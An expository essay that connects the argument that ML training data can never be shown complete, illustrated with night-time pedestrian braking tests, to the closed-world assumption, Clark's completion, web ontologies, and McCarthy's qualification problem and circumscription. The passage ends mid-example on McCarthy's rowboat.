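# The closed-world assumption, the qualification problem and the argument that training data can never be shown complete

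## The argument that training data can never be shown complete

The open-world argument in the safety engineering of machine learning is that nobody can show that a finite record of conditions contains every condition relevant to safe action in an unrestricted environment. Engineers raise it most often about self-driving cars, where the software that recognises pedestrians and other vehicles learns from examples rather than from written rules. People mark the pedestrians in a large set of recordings, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its answers match the marks. The recordings take the place of the written specification used in older kinds of engineering, so a safety engineer wants to know whether they leave anything out.

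The argument has four steps.

1. A system that is safe in an unrestricted environment responds properly to every condition that bears on the safety of its action.
2. The system's responses come from a training record, and that record covers finitely many conditions.
3. Nothing in the record rules out a further condition that is missing from it and bears on the action.
4. So nobody can show, from the record, that it covers every condition that bears on the action.

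A record is complete if it omits nothing relevant. The conclusion in step 4 is compatible with a record being complete. A company could, through diligence or luck, have recorded everything that will ever matter to its product and still have no way to prove it. A single known omission proves a record incomplete, but even a long search that finds none leaves the question open. "Training data is always incomplete" is a stronger claim than "nobody can show training data to be complete", and it needs support from facts about the world. Writers on safety often move from one claim to the other without saying so.

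### An automatic brake

A carmaker might train an automatic emergency brake on road recordings that its staff have labelled by weather, light and the road users in them. Real driving datasets are much like this. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each from more than 50,000 rides in the United States, with tags for six kinds of weather, three times of day and six types of scene, and boxes around objects of ten categories. The tags record conditions that matter for accuracy. For example, an object detector trained on 30,000 daytime images scored 30.6 on a standard accuracy measure for daytime scenes and 23.6 for the rest.

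Suppose the brake's makers label their recordings by six kinds of weather, three of light and four of road user. An engineer can easily show that the data is complete for these labels by checking that each of the 72 combinations has plenty of recordings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly defines complete data as data that covers the intended operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. But the recordings are complete only relative to their labels, and the open-world argument concerns whatever the labels leave out.

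Clothing, for instance, can affect whether a car brakes for a pedestrian at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying its clothes and the street lighting over 167 trials. With 20 lux of light on the crosswalk, the level that US federal guidance recommends, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% for a mannequin in plain black. When the black clothing had reflective strips at the joints and limbs, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed at all, at any level of lighting. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin once in 53 trials. The imaginary grid would give all of these encounters the same labels for light and road user, "night" and "pedestrian".

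Adding "clothing" to the labels would help only partly, because the effect of clothing depends on the light. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), an account of the same tests by IIHS, the insurers' research institute that ran them, the Honda did not slow for white clothing on an unlit road, slowed by 95% at 10 lux, and slowed by only 62% at 20 lux. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, covered four newer cars and found that high-visibility clothing did no harm by day. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. The makers would therefore need recordings of each kind of clothing in each kind of light. Four kinds of clothing would raise the number of combinations from 72 to 288, and ten more yes-or-no labels would raise it to 294,912.

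These tests do not prove that any training data had a gap. Kidd and Spivey did not examine how the makers built the brakes, and they say the reason for the failures is unclear. The brakes may have registered the strips as separate segments instead of a human form, and the fault may lie in the sensors. The engineer Phil Koopman describes a more fitting case in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

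### The case as safety engineers put it

Poddey, Brade and two colleagues at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, set out an early and unusually thorough version of the argument in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019). They asked what it takes to validate a self-driving system, meaning to justify the belief that it poses no unreasonable risk. They call a public road an open context because it has "infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects" and keeps changing, so that new ones appear after the product has gone on sale.

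On their account, validation has to relate a system's purpose, its context and its realization, meaning the hardware and software actually built. They hold that none of these can be described completely in formal terms. The context is too varied. The purpose depends on expectations that customers and society never fully state. People can often say what a car should do in a particular situation, but to say it in advance they would have to think of that situation. The behaviour of a complex realization emerges from how its parts interact, so it can differ from what its designers expect.

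The three also depend on one another, so nobody can list the relevant conditions by studying the road alone. Metal structures by the roadside matter to a car with radar, but heat radiation does not matter to a car without a heat sensor unless it disturbs some other part of the car. The reflective strips stopped two cars from braking but hardly affected the third on the same crosswalk.

Poddey and colleagues derive from this what they call the representativeness challenge. A statistical argument for safety generalizes from a sample of driving to all driving, and it is sound only if the sample reflects the whole in the respects that matter. Checking this requires knowing which respects matter. They argue that nobody can get a representative sample in a changing open context without a valid analysis of purpose, context and realization together, and they have already argued that no such analysis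 can be formally complete. This is one reason they call it "fundamentally intractable" to establish a car's safety purely by driving a very large number of miles. They still want statistics as part of the evidence.

They also warn that engineers usually derive their tests from the same simplified picture of the world they used to design the system, so a system can pass because the test leaves out the same things as the design. Something like this may have happened with pedestrian braking. In the standard IIHS test the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. In the trials with varied clothing and lighting, it hit the mannequin 84% of the time. Kidd and Spivey suggest that standard mannequins may encourage carmakers to design too narrowly.

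The Bosch researchers assert that the context is infinite, but that alone would not be enough to support their argument. A road can have infinitely many characteristics while only a few dozen of them affect a brake. The argument also requires that nobody can identify the relevant ones with certainty, and the researchers are more cautious about this, calling the identification of all relevant settings "non-trivial or rather impossible". They are firmest in saying that, for a complex system in an open context, a formal proof that the underlying assumptions hold is impossible. They do not conclude that nobody should build such systems. They lower the target from no risk to no unacceptable losses, and they ask makers to write down their assumptions and keep monitoring them after release.

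The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes a similar position. It describes many of the fields where engineers want to use machine learning as open worlds, in which a system will meet novel objects, vehicles or diseases even within its intended domain. Data specifies what a learned component should do, and "this specification will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs.

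This is certainly true of the number of possible inputs. The number of possible colour frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than six million digits. But a record can omit nearly all of these frames and still cover every relevant condition. Two pictures of the same cyclist taken a millisecond apart are different inputs, and no engineer needs both. The National Academies allow for this when they write that safety depends on assuming a kind of smoothness, so that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. The serious doubt is whether the examples vary in every direction that matters. The National Academies' formal finding on this point, which is very close to step 4, is that the validity of learned components rests on the assumption that the training data exercises all the important directions of variation, and that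 such assumptions "cannot be checked prior to deployment".

Instead of relying on complete training data, the car's makers could add a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in that data. The National Academies recommend such detectors and also explain why they can miss novel inputs. A learned system tends to represent only the features of its inputs that its training task required. If the reflectivity of clothing never varied in the recordings, the system may have no internal measure of it, and the detector may then fail to flag a worker wearing reflective strips. Engineers can test the detector on novelties they have thought of, but again they cannot test whether those resemble the ones the car will meet until it is on the road.

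*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by engineers from a German university and several transport and electronics companies, argues that much of the trouble would exist without machine learning. Developers cannot foresee at design time every situation that an automated vehicle will meet, whether they build it with learned components or hand-written rules. Questions about class labels, class distributions and dataset coverage are specific to learning, but both approaches face uncertainty about the open context. If this is right, anyone who has tried to write out the conditions for safe action by hand should have met the same problem.

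Koopman states the argument most bluntly and also concedes the most. For Koopman, an edge case is anything that the training data under-represents, and there are "for practical purposes, an infinite number" of them. Many involve only familiar objects. A person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross, so the car should stop, wait and then go. A person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is a construction worker, so the car should stay put until the sign turns. Any respectable dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are combined. Yet he writes that the safety question "was never about catching them all" but about whether companies can catch enough of them to leave a risk that people will accept. He therefore gives up step 1 as it stands but keeps step 4.

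### Entailment and monotonic reasoning

Step 3, the claim that nothing in the record rules out a further condition, is a logical one that some notation can make exact. A predicate is an expression for a property or a relation, such as Night( ) or Pedestrian( ). Filling the gap with a name produces a basic fact. For example, Night(r17) means that recording 17 shows a night scene. If we consider only the labels and not the pictures, a training record is a finite list of basic facts.

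A set of sentences entails another sentence if that sentence is true in every situation in which the whole set is true. For example, Pedestrian(r17) and "the brake must act in every recording that has a pedestrian in it" together entail that the brake must act in recording 17. To show that a set does not entail a sentence, it is enough to describe one situation in which the whole set is true and the sentence is false.

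Now let Relevant( ) mean "bears on whether the brake should act", and let the record consist of these facts:

Relevant(rain), Relevant(darkness), Relevant(cyclist)

The claim that this record is complete is a further sentence:

For every x, if Relevant(x), then x = rain or x = darkness or x = cyclist.

In a situation where rain, darkness, cyclists and reflective strips are all relevant, every fact in the record is true but the completeness sentence is false. The record therefore does not entail its own completeness. The same argument works for a list of three million such facts, so collecting more of them never proves completeness. Adding the premise "and nothing else is relevant" would prove it, but that premise is the claim that needs support.

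This proof is sound, but it is not enough to show that the completeness of training data can never be established. It applies equally well to a list of the days of the week, which people know to be complete on grounds other than the seven facts in it. The open-world argument therefore also depends on the claim that no such grounds are available for the conditions on a road, and logic alone cannot prove that claim.

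Entailment is also monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This follows from the definition, because any situation that makes a set of sentences true also makes every subset of it true, along with whatever that subset entails. If we add Relevant(strips) to the record, on the understanding that strips are none of the other three things, the premises entail that the old list was incomplete, and no further premise can remove that conclusion.

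Much everyday reasoning works differently. A driver who sees nothing in the lane concludes that it is clear, then withdraws that conclusion on noticing a worker beside a parked van. The driver keeps every earlier premise but drops the conclusion because of a new one. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. People reason this way when they treat a list as complete until something new turns up. A car maker also does so when it follows the Bosch advice, acts on written assumptions and revises them after an incident.

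Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence studied lists of this kind from 1969 on, though their lists contained sentences where today's engineers have recordings. Three of the problems they met resemble the engineers' own, whether or not the engineers had that work in mind. In logic, the frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect; philosophers use the name for the problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant. John McCarthy's qualification problem is that nobody can state in advance every condition that can prevent an everyday action or its usual effect. Raymond Reiter's closed-world assumption counts a basic fact as false if it does not follow from the database, which raises the problem of when a list can be trusted to be complete. Does the work on these problems show that a list of relevant conditions cannot be completed in principle,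 or only that it cannot be completed when written in certain ways? How much of the answer applies to a collection of recordings?

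## Treating what is not recorded as false

People treat many lists as complete without proving that they are, and this usually causes no problems. A traveller who finds no direct flight in an airline's timetable and books a connection has drawn a negative conclusion from a list of positive facts. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) made this kind of inference a rule of logic, which he called the closed-world assumption. He presented the report at a workshop in Toulouse and chose a fitting example, in which someone who finds no entry saying that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it does not. The report was published as a book chapter in 1978, and his name for the rule is still used.

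The rule saves a lot of writing, because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) gives the example of a database of orders, each with a number, a part, a supplier, a quantity and a delivery date. To store the negative facts too, a clerk would have to write that order 7348 is not an order for 57,942 units of a certain part from a certain supplier by 29 January 1990, and do the same for every other combination. These entries would fill the database but give its users almost no information.

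### Four teachers and three students

Reiter's main illustration is a school with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database contains one relation, Teach( ), with four entries:

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | |
| b | | yes | |
| c | | | yes |
| d | | | |

There are twelve possible pairs, so eight cells are blank. Under the open-world assumption, the question "Who does not teach B?" has no answers. A teacher counts as an answer only if the database entails that this teacher does not teach B, and the four entries would all still be true if c or d also taught B. Each blank could correspond to a true fact or a false one, so the entries fit 2⁸ = 256 teaching arrangements, and the open-world assumption allows all of them. The closed-world assumption allows only the arrangement in which every blank means "no",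 which gives {c, d}, the answer a reader would give from the table.

Let DB be the database and P(t) any basic fact, where P is a predicate and t is a name or sequence of names.

If DB does not entail P(t), add "not P(t)".

N is the set of all these added negations. An answer under the closed-world assumption is whatever DB and N together entail. In the school example, N has eight members, including "not Teach(c, B)" and "not Teach(d, B)".

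The rule mentions entailment because a fact can be missing from the table and still follow from it. In another of Reiter's examples, the table lists the supplier Acme only for part p1, but whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts. Acme therefore also supplies p2 and p3, and the rule must not treat those facts as false. Nobody has to write N down. Reiter proved that if DB and N are consistent, a question about a single positive relation has the same answers under the open-world and closed-world assumptions. To find who does not teach B, a program can find who does without using N, which gives {a, b}, and remove them from the list of teachers.

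Reiter said that leaving negative facts unwritten "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school's secretary did not know whether a teaches C, nobody could justifiably read that blank as "no". Reiter thought the presumption was warranted in most applications, which was reasonable for the databases he had in mind. But a training record lacks this same premise, "and nothing else is relevant". The rule lets people use the premise without writing it out, but gives them no evidence for it.

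This reasoning is nonmonotonic. If the secretary adds Teach(c, B), then c drops out of the answer to "Who does not teach B?", although every earlier entry is still there. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, distinguish two situations in which people reason like this. In the first, the information is already complete, as in a timetable, and the rule is shorthand for a long list of absent connections that could in principle be written out. In the second, the information is incomplete, and people jump to a conclusion that they may have to take back, as when they hear that Tweety is a bird, conclude that Tweety flies, and then learn that Tweety is a penguin. Apt and Bol say that the first situation directly justifies the closed-world assumption. A carmaker that acts on a list of hazards until the next incident is in the second, even if its software treats the list like a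 timetable.

The meaning of a blank also depends on what people chose to list. Suchenek and Sunderraman point out that if a database lists delayed orders, every unlisted order is taken to be punctual, while if it lists punctual orders, every unlisted order is taken to be late. They recommend listing whichever is rarer, to save space. For an emergency brake, the choice affects safety. If its makers list the conditions that can disturb the brake and treat that list as complete, they will assume that every unlisted condition is harmless, and an omission can get someone killed. If they list the conditions in which the brake has passed a test, they will assume only that it has not passed in the unlisted ones, and an omission just leads them to run another test.

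### Why positive facts entail no negative fact

The school's database contains only bare entries, but adding general rules to it would not remove the need for the closed-world assumption. A short proof shows that rules with positive conclusions can never yield negative ones, however many rules are added.

A database entails no negative facts if it contains only definite clauses, which are basic facts and rules of the form "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then Q", where Q and all the P's are positive. To see why, consider a situation in which every possible basic fact is true, so that every teacher teaches every student and every supplier supplies every part. All the facts in the database are true there. So are all the rules, because a rule is false only when its conditions hold and its conclusion does not, and here every conclusion holds. The whole database is therefore true in a situation where c teaches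 B, so it does not entail that c does not teach B. The same argument applies to any other negative fact.

Grant and Minker (1989) observe in *Deductive database theories* that the set of all possible facts always satisfies a database of definite clauses, though this set is "too big" to be what the designer had in mind. Such a database therefore never implies the negation of a basic fact, as the textbook treatment in *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains.

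This strengthens the earlier result about the brake. A list of relevant conditions does not entail its own completeness, and no number of added positive rules changes that. The enlarged record is satisfied by a situation in which rain, darkness, cyclists and reflective strips are four different things and everything is relevant, so it does not entail that only the first three are relevant. Engineers can lengthen the list with rules such as "whatever blocks the camera is relevant", but to close it they have to add a closure axiom from outside the list, a sentence saying that the listed items are all the items of their kind.

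The theorem covers only positive premises. If the school also has the rule "nobody teaches both B and C", then the database entails that b does not teach C. So a database can entail negative statements, but only if someone has put negative statements into it. Engineers have some of these, such as the Bosch researchers' point about heat radiation and cars without heat sensors, though even that one came with an exception.

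### Where the rule contradicts the database

The closed-world assumption can also go wrong as a matter of pure logic. Suppose that a database contains a single sentence:

P(a) or P(b)

A database might contain only the statement "P(a) or P(b)". This does not entail P(a), since P(b) alone might be true, so the closed-world assumption adds "not P(a)". It does not entail P(b) either, so the assumption also adds "not P(b)". The database is now inconsistent, because the original statement requires at least one of the two to be true and the additions make both false.

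This can easily happen in practice. After the braking trials with reflective strips, an investigator might have reason to believe that either the image software or the sensors were at fault, but not know which. Treating every unproved fault as absent would mean concluding that neither was at fault. A sentence with "or" shows that the list of plain facts is incomplete, so Reiter's condition of total knowledge is not met.

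Reiter could not say exactly which databases stay consistent under the closed-world assumption, but he proved that a large class does, namely consistent databases of Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a clause with at most one positive part. Definite clauses are Horn clauses, and so are pure prohibitions such as "nobody teaches both B and C", but "P(a) or P(b)" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive parts.

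He left out the proof, but it can be reconstructed by reversing the previous argument. Instead of every basic fact being true, only those that the database entails are true, and all the others are false. The database's entries are then true. If the conditions of a rule are all true, the database entails them, so it also entails the conclusion, which is therefore true. A prohibition could fail only if the database entailed everything the prohibition forbids, but then the database would already have been inconsistent. So this smallest situation satisfies both the database and all the added negations. A database of definite clauses contains no prohibitions and can never be inconsistent, so closing it is always logically safe.

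However, consistency does not show that the list was complete. Deleting the entry Teach(a, B) from the school's table leaves the closed database consistent, but it now entails that a does not teach B, which is false. A contradiction appears only when the database itself indicates that something is missing, as "P(a) or P(b)" does. Checking the database's logic will not find an omission that nobody has noticed, because nothing in the database indicates it.

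In 1982, Jack Minker proposed the generalized closed-world assumption as a repair for databases that contain "or" statements. As Suchenek and Sunderraman formulate it, one may assume that a basic fact is false only if doing so yields no new positive conclusion. Suppose a database records that either supplier S2 or supplier S3 supplies part P1. One may not assume that S2 does not supply it, because that would yield the new conclusion that S3 does. The same reasoning applies to S3, so both facts remain undecided. One may still conclude that a third supplier, S1, does not supply the part if no sentence in the database connects the two.

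The same idea has a version in terms of situations. Call a situation minimal if the database is true in it but would become false if any of the true basic facts were taken away. Here there are two minimal situations, one in which only S2 supplies the part and one in which only S3 does. Minker's rule treats a basic fact as false when it is false in every minimal situation. (McCarthy's circumscription, a method of concluding that the only things with a property are those the stated facts require to have it, also rests on minimal situations.)

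Minker's rule avoids the contradiction but leaves open whether both suppliers could supply the part. Only one does in each minimal situation, but the rule decides basic facts one at a time and so does not yield "not both". Suchenek's extension of the rule does. The database theory that Reiter published in 1984 allows both alternatives to be true. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* works through his example of a firm, Foo, that supplies one of two parts or maybe both, and finds three situations that satisfy the theory. These are all sensible ways of closing the world around an "or", but they lead to different conclusions about what the closed world contains.

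The order of closing can also matter. In an example that Suchenek and Sunderraman adapt from Keith Clark, a student called J. Brown is recorded as taking one of two mathematics courses, and any student who does not take all the mathematics courses is a non-major. Written as a clause, the rule is that, for each course, Brown either takes it or is a non-major. This leaves two kinds of minimal situation. Either Brown does not take the other course and is a non-major, or Brown takes it and need not be a non-major. People reading the database would say that Brown is a non-major, but they get this answer only by closing the list of enrolments first and the list of non-majors second, an order that the clauses do not specify.

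### Clark's completion and negation as failure

At about the same time as Reiter, Clark found a way to write the closing assumption into the database itself. He treated the rules for a predicate as a full definition of it. Take two rules:

Slippery(road) if Icy(road).
Slippery(road) if Oily(road).

These say when the road is slippery but leave room for other causes, such as wet leaves. Clark's completion replaces them with a single sentence:

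Slippery(road) if and only if Icy(road) or Oily(road).

The completion rules out leaves as a cause of slipperiness. It also makes any predicate with no rules or entries false of everything, so if the database has none for ice or oil, its completion entails that the road is not slippery.

For a plain list, the completion is a closure axiom. The record of conditions that matter to the brake becomes "for every x, Relevant(x) if and only if x = rain or x = darkness or x = cyclist". The "only if" half is the same completeness sentence that the record did not entail. A program can produce such a sentence mechanically from any list, even one with half its entries missing. This is convenient, but it means that being able to produce the sentence is no evidence that the list is complete.

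*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, in a later chapter of the same textbook, shows an advantage of the assumption. Given entries for courses and enrolments, definite clauses alone cannot define an empty course, because they always allow a situation in which every course has someone enrolled. Adding the completion makes the definition possible. The textbook also notes that some conclusions depend on different names referring to different people. If Huan, Manpreet and Karan are the only listed students, the completion makes them the only students, but we can conclude that Kim is not a student only if "Kim" is not another name for one of the three.

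Negation as failure is the procedure that goes with the completion. According to Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, a program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. For example:

Clear(lane) if not Blocked(lane).
Blocked(lane) if Parked(van, lane).

To find out whether the lane is clear, the program tries to prove that it is blocked. The proof requires a parked van, but no entry mentions one, so the proof fails and the program reports that the lane is clear. Clark showed that every negative conclusion his procedure reaches follows from the completed database by ordinary entailment, so these conclusions are true if the completion is true. But the program reports a clear lane whether camera footage showed no van or nobody checked.

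Reiter's rule treats a fact as false if it cannot be proved, but Apt and Bol note that for logic programs in general, no method can always determine whether a fact is unprovable. Clark's procedure therefore treats a fact as false only if the search for a proof fails after finitely many steps. If the only rule is "P if P", the search loops forever, so Clark's procedure gives no answer, while Reiter's rule gives "not P".

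What completion implies also depends on how people write their rules, so two teams that know the same things could end up with opposite defaults. Suppose we know that Pat is a parent of Gary. Suchenek and Sunderraman compare two programs, one with the rule "Pat is Gary's father if Pat is his parent and not his mother" and the other with "Pat is Gary's mother if Pat is his parent and not his father". In ordinary logic the two rules are equivalent, since each means that a parent is a father or a mother. But when asked whether Pat is Gary's father, the first program answers yes and the second answers no, because each treats whatever it has no rule for as false. Completing some rules produces a contradiction. For example, "P if not P" becomes "P if and only if not P".

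### Things that have no name

Reiter's original rule applies only to individuals named in the database. It lets us conclude that d does not teach B, but nothing about a fifth teacher whom the database does not name. This caused no problem in his school example, because he had stipulated before applying the rule that a, b, c and d were the only teachers.

Reiter, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, the 1984 work mentioned above, separated the assumptions that an ordinary database relies on. The closed-world assumption is that a relation holds only where the database implies that it does. The unique name assumption is that different names stand for different things. The domain closure assumption is that the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist. As an axiom, domain closure says:

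For every x, x = c₁ or x = c₂ or … or x = cₙ,

where c₁ to cₙ are all the names in the database. Consider these two entries:

Tested(rain).
Tested(darkness).

These statements do not entail that everything has been tested, because there may be a third thing without a name. Reiter's original rule does not help, since it only adds negations about named things. The conclusion does follow if we add the axiom "for every x, x = rain or x = darkness".

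This kind of gap is more worrying for the brake. Engineers who have a word for reflective strips can at least ask whether strips are on the list, but they won't think to ask about a condition that nobody has named. Domain closure would exclude such conditions by assuming that nothing unnamed exists, which is absurd for a public road. A safety case needs only a weaker assumption. The completion of Relevant( ), together with a test for each condition on the list, is enough to conclude that every relevant condition has been tested. The completion begins "for every x", so it covers unnamed things too. It allows the road to contain any number of things that are not on the list, but it requires that none of them be relevant, and the engineers have no proof of that.

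A closed database can still represent a known gap. *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* (Reiter, 1983) gives an example in which supplier A supplies part p1, supplier B supplies p2, and an unknown supplier supplies p3. Reiter names the unknown supplier w and omits the axioms that would make w distinct from A and B. The database then does not entail that A does not supply p3, because A may be w, but the uncertainty is limited to p3, and the database still entails that A does not supply p2. The method works only if somebody knows that p3 has a supplier and enters w, so it cannot account for a part that nobody has heard of.

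Reiter writes the closing assumption here as "if and only if" sentences, so the logic is monotonic again, and the people who maintain the database have to do the revising. If they discover that A supplies p2 after all, they cannot simply add this, because it contradicts the old sentence about who supplies what. They have to replace that sentence with a longer one.

### Why web ontologies keep the world open

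Web ontology languages let people publish definitions and facts in a formal form that programs can combine across websites. Their designers chose the open-world assumption, and most large knowledge bases built from the web also use it. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) explain why it would be a mistake to treat whatever is missing from such a knowledge base as false. The sources have gaps, some documents are inaccessible, and people have limited time. Programs that extract facts from text also miss many of them, and the best found only 75% of the facts in one popular benchmark. Completeness is not always wanted either, since YAGO, one of these knowledge bases, would gain little from an entry for every American.

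Their running example is a small knowledge base about Marie Curie. It contains her Nobel Prize in Physics and her Polish citizenship but lacks her Nobel Prize in Chemistry and her Russian and French citizenships. Under the closed-world assumption, it would entail that she never won the chemistry prize, whereas under the open-world assumption, the answer to whether she won it is "unknown", which is unhelpful but true.

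There is also a logical reason to leave lists open, which is that closed lists can contradict each other when merged. Suppose that one website lists only Curie's Polish citizenship and another lists only her French one. If each site treats its list as complete, the first implies that she was not French and the second that she was not Polish, so a program that combines them gets contradictions. If both leave their lists open, the program gets two citizenships. Because ordinary entailment is monotonic, people can add a new source without rechecking old conclusions, which suits a web where nobody is in charge of the whole collection.

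Razniewski and colleagues write that the open-world assumption makes it impossible to answer "no" to any query. They define a knowledge base as a finite set of positive statements, and for such sets the claim restates the theorem about positive facts. But the claim is too strong for languages that allow constraints. If a person can have only one birthplace, an entry giving Warsaw as someone's birthplace rules out Paris, because the constraint supplies the negative information that the entries lack.

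People often close some parts of a knowledge base and leave others open. One common shortcut is to assume that if the knowledge base lists any values of a relation for a subject, it lists them all. This is safe for birthplaces but can fail badly for awards. If Curie received 37 awards, as Razniewski and colleagues suppose in one example, and the knowledge base lists two, the shortcut leads to the false conclusion that she did not receive the other 35. A more careful method is for a curator to state that a particular list is complete, for instance that the knowledge base has every student Curie advised. Louis de Broglie's absence from that list then implies that she did not advise him. The curator's statement is a closure axiom for one small part of the knowledge base, and its reliability depends on the curator's reasons for making it.

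Even a diligent curator can complete a list only if the relation it records has definite limits. Razniewski and colleagues contrast the member states of the United Nations, which anyone can count, with Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate counted as hobbies. Until somebody decides what a hobby is, there is no complete list to compare with the recorded one. They therefore consider only well-defined relations, such as hobbies pursued in a registered association. An engineer could restrict "relevant to braking" in the same way, for example to conditions that change the stopping distance by more than a metre in a specified test, but a vehicle could still hit a pedestrian under conditions that the test leaves out.

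## Why the preconditions of an action cannot all be listed

The conditions for an everyday action are even harder to list in full than Einstein's hobbies. McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted programs to plan by reasoning from written sentences, including facts so ordinary that people seldom state them. One such fact is that a boat can take people across a river. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he tried to write this as a general rule. Slightly shortened, the rule was that if a boat is at one point on the shore, some things enter it, someone propels it to another point and the things get out, then they will be at the second point.

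McCarthy found this rule "too rigid to be true", because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. An author can add both exceptions to the rule, but a critic will then demand another, for example that a passing hawk may drop a cow turd on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. If the author adds this too, the critic will think of something else. McCarthy called such exceptions qualifications, and the difficulty of stating them all the qualification problem.

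### Rivers and puzzles

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) adds that the boat's oars and rowlocks must be unbroken and fit each other, and remarks that however long the list gets, anyone can still think of more requirements. This remark is about what people can think of. McCarthy did not prove that the boat has infinitely many qualifications, so a patient author might conceivably list every requirement a critic could raise. The 1977 paper gives a better reason, which is that "we are not willing to delimit in advance" the circumstances that may prevent the use of the boat.

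People can list every obstacle to an action when they have the authority to decide what counts as one. The designer of a board game can make it a rule that only a leak or a missing oar stops a boat, and the list is then complete because the rules determine what happens in the game. Nobody has this authority over a real river. Someone could declare the list complete, but the declaration would be false as soon as anything else stopped a boat.

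McCarthy made a similar contrast with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the puzzle's author rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought it would be "cheating" to add a statement that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve the puzzle without being told. They follow a convention that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle and common knowledge imply. McCarthy wrote that if six such people were at a real river, one would treat the absence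 of a bridge only as a hypothesis.

An author could also try to answer the critic with a more general condition, such as "nothing prevents the crossing". McCarthy adopted this condition, but admitted that, taken literally, it conveys no information, because it amounts to saying that people can use a boat unless they can't. It covers every obstacle but, unlike a specific condition such as "the oars are aboard", gives a traveller nothing to check. McCarthy valued it because it suggests making a plan to use the boat. To act on the plan, a program still needs some way to conclude that nothing prevents the crossing.

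### Circumscription

McCarthy's method for reaching this conclusion was circumscription, which assumes that the only things with a property are those that the known facts require to have it. Let A(P) be the known facts, written as one sentence that mentions the property P. The 1980 version of circumscription adds the following sentence for every condition Φ that the language can express:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

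The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". A(Φ) is the set of facts with Φ put in place of P. The first part is true if the facts still hold after this replacement, and the second is true if Φ covers nothing that P does not. If both are true, the formula implies that P covers nothing beyond Φ, so P is as narrow as the facts allow.

For example, suppose the brake's record lists rain, darkness and cyclists, and let Φ(x) be "x = rain or x = darkness or x = cyclist". The facts still hold when Φ replaces Relevant, and everything that satisfies Φ is relevant. Circumscription therefore yields the completeness sentence, which the record did not entail. McCarthy's own example has the same form but uses three toy blocks. As with Clark's completion, deriving the sentence this way is no evidence that the list is complete.

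Circumscription avoids the contradiction that Reiter's original rule produces from statements with "or". Applied to "A is a block or B is a block", circumscription lets us conclude that either A is the only block or B is. An earlier version of the formula lacked its second part and would have produced the same contradiction. McCarthy credited the correction to suggestions from Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes in 1979.

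He also described the method in terms of minimal situations. A situation is minimal here if removing one or more instances of P, while keeping everything else the same, would make the facts false. He proved that whatever follows from the formula is true in every minimal situation.

### The boat worked through

To apply this to the boat, McCarthy first treated obstacles as things, so that a leak or a lack of oars could "prevent" a crossing. He expected some philosophers to object, and challenged them to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such things. In a draft of 1982, *A Bird Can Fly*, he used the same device for a bird that can fly unless something prevents it. He was replying to Marvin Minsky, who had argued that logic was unsuitable for common sense knowledge. By the time of *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*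 (1986), he was mostly minimizing abnormality, with a predicate usually written Ab( ). For a rowboat b, the facts might be:

1. Rowboat(b).
2. For every x, if Rowboat(x) and not Ab(x), then Usable(x).
3. For every x, if Leaks(x), then Ab(x).
4. For every x, if Oarless(x), then Ab(x).

These four facts do not entail that the boat is usable, because they can all be true even if it leaks and sinks. Circumscription restricts the inference to situations in which as few things as possible are abnormal, while the other predicates take whatever values fit. The four facts can all be true with nothing abnormal, so the boat is normal in all of these situations. The second fact then implies that the boat is usable, and the third and fourth imply that it has no leak and is not short of oars, although nobody has inspected it.

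(The 1980 formula keeps the other predicates fixed while P shrinks. Under that version, a program would first have to minimize leaks and missing oars in separate steps. McCarthy suggested a step of this kind for a block that might be too heavy to move.)

Now suppose that someone reports a leak:

5. Leaks(b).

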